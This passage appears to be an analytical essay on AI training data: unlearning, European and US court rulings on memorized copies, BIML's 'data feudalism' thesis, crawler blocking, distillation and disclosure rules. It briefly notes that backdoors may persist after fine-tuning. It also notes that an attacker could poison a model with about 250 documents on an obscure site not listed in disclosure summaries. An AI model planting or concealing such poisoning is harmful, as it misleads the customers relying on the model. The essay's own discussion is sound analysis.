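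Machine unlearning addresses the deletion problem that McGraw and colleagues raised. The surest method is to retrain without the unwanted data, but for a large model this is far too expensive to repeat for every request. A developer can instead train separate models on separate portions of the data and retrain only the one affected, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Most researchers working on unlearning in language models try to adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. This is far cheaper, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone and not just harder to reach. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten material with a little further training. These results support the 2020 judgment that deletion is difficult without retraining.

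### Courts on whether a model contains its training data

Courts have now reached conflicting results on the legal claim of 2020. The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and the Munich regional court ruled in November 2025 that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's output and those memorized inside the model can be infringing copies. An appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

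The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the AI music company Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still counts as a copy, and held that a model contains a song if someone can extract the song from it. It found infringement in the training, in the memorization, in offering the model to the public and in the output. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026), in the German newspaper taz, reported that Suno must pay damages.

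In London, the photo agency Getty Images lost on the corresponding point. It had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but withdrew its main copyright claim because it could not prove that the training took place in Britain, BusinessCloud reported. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), holding that a model which does not store or reproduce any copyright works is not such a copy.

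The conflict between the Suno judgment and this one is smaller than the direct contradiction The Freelance describes. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that both sides in London had agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store training images, so the judge did not have to rule on memorization. That agreement is surprising, because the Carlini work Farrow mentioned had recovered close copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion. Getty was due to argue its appeal before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

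Two early American rulings held that training can be fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. No model that Cooper and colleagues tested yielded even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by the novelist Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff against Meta, which suggests why such evidence might be difficult to produce. They conclude that class actions are poorly suited to such claims, because a model may contain almost all of one author's book and almost none of another's.

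McGraw and colleagues were right that weights could become legally encumbered, but the Munich rulings were based on songs being recoverable, which is a narrower ground than McGraw and colleagues' point that training always encodes its input. If other courts adopt the Munich view, developers who publish their weights will be the most exposed, because every download could count as distributing a copy. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court could also order the model destroyed. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they would not protect every open model, since some developers may have made training choices that they knew would increase memorization.

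## Data feudalism and the closed foundation model, 2024 to 2026

Developers rarely disclose what they trained a model on, even when they publish its weights. BIML's second major report, which McGraw, Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett released on January 24, 2024, centers on this secrecy. They adapted the 78 risks of 2020 for large language models, producing a list of 81, and assigned 23 to the "black box", meaning the vendor's undisclosed decisions about how a foundation model is made. In their summary, excerpted in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), they call managing these 23 risks the biggest challenge in using the technology securely.

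### What the vendor decides

Google made every design decision for its own translation system, the example in the 2020 report, but a bank that builds on another company's foundation model leaves some of those decisions to the vendor. McGraw told Decipher that four of the nine components in BIML's diagram had disappeared into the black box, and that the vendor now chooses the training set, how to divide it and how to judge when training is finished. Those choices belong to three of the components: dataset assembly, datasets and evaluation. The fourth is probably the learning algorithm, which the vendor also chooses.

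The bank accepts these decisions without knowing what they were. It also has little basis for choosing between vendors, because BIML found no useful measures for comparing their models. European legal guidance raises the same concern. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, warns that in a concentrated market, an organization's ability to obey privacy law depends on technical decisions by a handful of suppliers, though the organization keeps its legal duties.

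Vendors also make risk decisions after release. The newsletter Resilient Cyber described how Anthropic's automatic filters flagged security engineers' legitimate work on software flaws as dangerous and could move the engineers to a different model in the middle of a task. It considered this a rational safety measure but a real burden on the engineers.

Customers still have some control. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in May 2026, McGraw asked Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud and still an adviser there, whether anyone could control training sets or whether "we're done with that". Venables replied that few organizations govern their data well. He also listed measures customers can take without seeing inside the model, such as limiting an AI agent's permissions and testing it continuously.

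McGraw is more pessimistic about fine-tuning. He told Ajao, in *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, that training a foundation model further on a company's own material hides the built-in risks without removing them. That is too sweeping, since Souly and colleagues weakened one of their backdoors with further training on clean text. But a customer who doesn't know about a backdoor cannot tell whether fine-tuning has removed it.

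### The argument for data feudalism

BIML's press release, Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), explains why most companies depend on these vendors. They lack the resources to build their own models, "primarily because vendors are siloing access to the ocean of data", which BIML calls a kind of data feudalism. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa developed the idea in their Lawfare essay that July. Their argument has four steps:

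1. The first developers scraped an internet that was mostly open, and kept what they had collected.
2. ChatGPT's success showed how valuable the data were, so their owners restricted access and large companies stopped sharing datasets with one another.
3. Machine-written text spread through the part of the internet that was still open, making later scrapes worse than early ones.
4. The early scrapers therefore keep an advantage, and everyone else has to use their models and accept their decisions about risk.

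The essay compares data to land and the internet to a wilderness that its first settlers are now fencing with barbed wire. Like squatters, the settlers hope to become legal owners by occupying the land openly for long enough. It also compares a few public datasets to parks, the large platforms to feudal lords, and the people whose posts and searches produce the data to serfs.

McGraw and colleagues asked ChatGPT to define "data feudalism" and judged its answer "not quite" right, because in their analogy data are land. Later in the essay they define the term almost as ChatGPT did, as a concentration of power in a few digital companies, reminiscent of feudal society.

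McGraw and colleagues also ask who owns the data, and they treat both privacy and copyright as forms of property right. Privacy law may cover records of people's behavior, such as their searches, while copyright covers articles and other works. In practice a platform usually gets its users' permission through terms of service, which the essay calls "a coerced consent". Someone who has spent ten years answering questions on a forum can refuse new terms only by leaving. McGraw and colleagues warn that this could discourage the volunteers who created the data, and they point to discontent on Reddit and Stack Overflow.

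The analogy has a weakness because data, unlike land, can be copied. One company can copy Wikipedia without stopping another from doing the same, so an early scraper gains a lasting advantage only if others can no longer get the same text. The essay also blurs the difference between companies that scraped data and companies that own it. OpenAI was among the first to scrape the web, but it owns no forum or newspaper, and new limits on scraping Reddit shut it out too. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are closer to feudal lords, since each trains models and has a platform that produces new data.

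McGraw told Farrow that Musk bought Twitter for its data, but the timing makes this doubtful. Musk agreed to the purchase in April 2022, tried to withdraw in July and completed it in October, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. The data became valuable to him afterward, and xAI bought the platform, by then called X, in March 2025.

Some of the technical details are unreliable. The essay lists PaLM and Chinchilla as datasets, but both are language models built at Google. The Farrow interview gives 1.4 trillion as both the number of parameters in GPT-4 and the number of examples it trained on. McGraw gave Decipher figures of 1.7 trillion connections and 14 trillion examples for "today's LLMs". OpenAI never published such figures for GPT-4, and McGraw told Farrow that he had found his by "fishing around a lot". Chinchilla's makers reported training it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which may be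 the source of the 1.4 trillion figure in the interview.

### Fences, fees and settlements

The second step has held up best. In July 2024, the month of the essay, the Data Provenance Initiative published a study of C4, a widely used training set drawn from the web. It found that in a single year, website owners had put about 5% of C4's text off limits to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. The owners did this through robots.txt, a file of requests that crawlers can ignore.

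In July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and started a trial of paid crawling. In the trial, Cloudflare's server responds to a crawler's page request with a price and sends the page only if the crawler agrees to pay.

Large data owners negotiate directly with developers. Google reportedly agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with News Corp that May was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. These prices favor rich developers, as McGraw would expect. But much of the money goes to publishers, whom the essay describes as demanding compensation for data that others had already taken.

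Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement, which Alsup preliminarily approved that September, did not require Anthropic to withdraw any model.

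Alsup also held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A newcomer can do the same if other courts agree. If each book costs $20 to buy and scan, a million books would cost $20 million, less than a third of the $63 million that McGraw and Farrow discussed for GPT-4.

Google's position is harder to copy. A publisher can tell Google not to train Gemini on its pages, but this does not keep them out of the AI summaries in Google Search. Blocking the crawler that feeds search would also remove the publisher from the search results. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a search monopoly, ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behavior with qualified competitors. The order covers some of Google's search data, one of the enclosures that McGraw and colleagues named, but its purpose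 was to restore competition in search, not to supply training data. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing.

### Public text and the advantage of going first

The third step is weaker. The essay claims that only those who scraped the internet by 2021 have data free of other models' output. Machine-written text has spread since then, but Common Crawl's public snapshots go back to 2008. In April 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens from those snapshots. Days earlier, Meta had announced Llama 3, which was trained on about the same amount. A newcomer could therefore get early web text in the quantity that a leading developer used, although some publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their articles.

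In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), researchers in Switzerland trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without text from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. Excluding that text made almost no difference to general knowledge but reduced performance in specialized areas such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the material. This suggests that opt-outs matter more for a medical model than for a general chatbot, at least at this small size.

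Scarcity could still make private data more valuable. The essay cites a forecast by Pablo Villalobos and others that models will run out of new public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times the size of Llama 3's training set. If training sets doubled every year from 2024, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2028. It is too early to judge the forecast because its period has only just begun, and it is hard to check because leading developers now seldom publish the size of their training sets.

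Developers could also keep making progress after running out of new human text, although the land analogy implies otherwise. They can reuse text, train on images and audio, or have a model rephrase existing pages, which Kang and colleagues found could speed up training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs little new human text. These methods reduce the advantage of a large private archive, but all require more computing.

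### Computing as the larger barrier

McGraw's own account gives a reason to doubt the fourth step. BIML blamed companies' dependence mainly on access to data, but nearly all of the GPT-4 cost that McGraw and Farrow discussed was for computing. The Lawfare essay also mentions developers who call themselves "GPU-poor", a joke about their lack of processors.

Training on more data takes more computing. A training run requires about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The researchers who built Chinchilla found that, for a fixed computing budget, roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the best results. Under that rule, *N* is *D*/20 and the total is 0.3 × *D*², so ten times as much text requires a hundred times as much computing. Many developers now train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, so their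 costs rise more slowly, but free access to the whole data ocean would still be of little use to a company that could not afford to process it.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a good test because it was founded in 2023, after Twitter and Reddit had announced charges for bulk access to their data, and so was not among the early scrapers. By December 2024 it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens and come close to the performance of the leading American models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that year that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, and he did not name data as the obstacle.

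Other Chinese companies followed. In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model of about 744 billion parameters, which Resilient Cyber cites to argue that open weights "have caught up". This is a slight overstatement, since the best closed models were still some months ahead at the end of the year. But McGraw's argument would suggest a much larger gap. He told Decipher in January 2024 that "you can't build your own model because you don't have access to the data" (*For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*).

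Some of these newcomers may also have depended on the leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, they got around the restrictions on human text by relying on the output of companies that McGraw calls feudal lords. Those companies forbid distillation and can make it harder, but they have not stopped it.

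### A list of ingredients

McGraw described the 23 black-box risks as "screaming out for regulation" in the abstract of a 2024 keynote. The BIML report gives regulators suggestions for managing each risk, or at least for opening that part of the model to inspection. His simplest proposal is a label, like the one on a can of food, that lists what went into the model and how the vendor fine-tuned it. A customer could then ask why the training data included Reddit, or object to the use of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts.

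BIML wants governments to regulate the makers of foundation models before the models' users. In a report quoted in Dark Reading, BIML says it is "folly" to control the use of these models without controlling their design. The European Union has roughly followed that order. Its AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, before the act's main rules on high-risk uses were due to apply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

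The Commission's form for these summaries is close to McGraw's label. A provider must name the large public datasets it used, state whether it also used licensed, customer or synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. This would answer his question about Reddit. It would do little against poisoning, because an attacker could put 250 documents on an obscure site outside the top 10%, and the list does not show which pages from a domain went into the model.

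California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers the sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and any use of synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own and lets developers decide how much detail is enough. xAI sued to block it, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it.

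McGraw argues that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, is no substitute for disclosure. In 2023, a White House-backed event at the DEF CON hacking conference invited hackers to red-team several chatbots, and he told Farrow that the idea made him angry. He fears that officials will declare a system secure once it has survived the known attacks.

McGraw is right that a tester cannot work out from a chatbot's answers where its training data came from. But someone still has to test the finished model to find out whether it can help a person break into a network, because a list of sources will not show that.

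### Smaller models and open data

McGraw and colleagues also recommend smaller models, trained for one purpose on data that a community of specialists controls. They cite medical pathology, and social scientists who found fine-tuned models more reliable than general ones for classifying research material. This advice conflicts with McGraw's remark to Farrow a few months earlier that all of Virginia's case law would be a "data puddle", far too little to build a language model. A specialist can get around the shortage by fine-tuning a foundation model, but then depends on a model that is a black box. A pathology group that trains an image classifier from scratch avoids the problem because the classifier does not need to learn language.

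Open weights solve only part of the problem of data feudalism. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 can run it privately, modify it and keep using it whatever the vendor later decides. But it cannot inspect the training data, which Z.ai, like DeepSeek and most other leading open-weight developers, does not publish. Even the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires only detailed information about the training data, not the data themselves.

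The main exception is still OLMo. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 together with its training collection of about 9 trillion tokens. Swiss universities had done something similar that September with Apertus, whose training data excludes sites whose owners have opted out. The nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners went further on ownership by collecting the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size.

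These projects show that a developer can build a capable language model without a large secret dataset. But their models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GLM-5.2's total, so a company that insists on inspecting the training data usually has to accept a weaker model.
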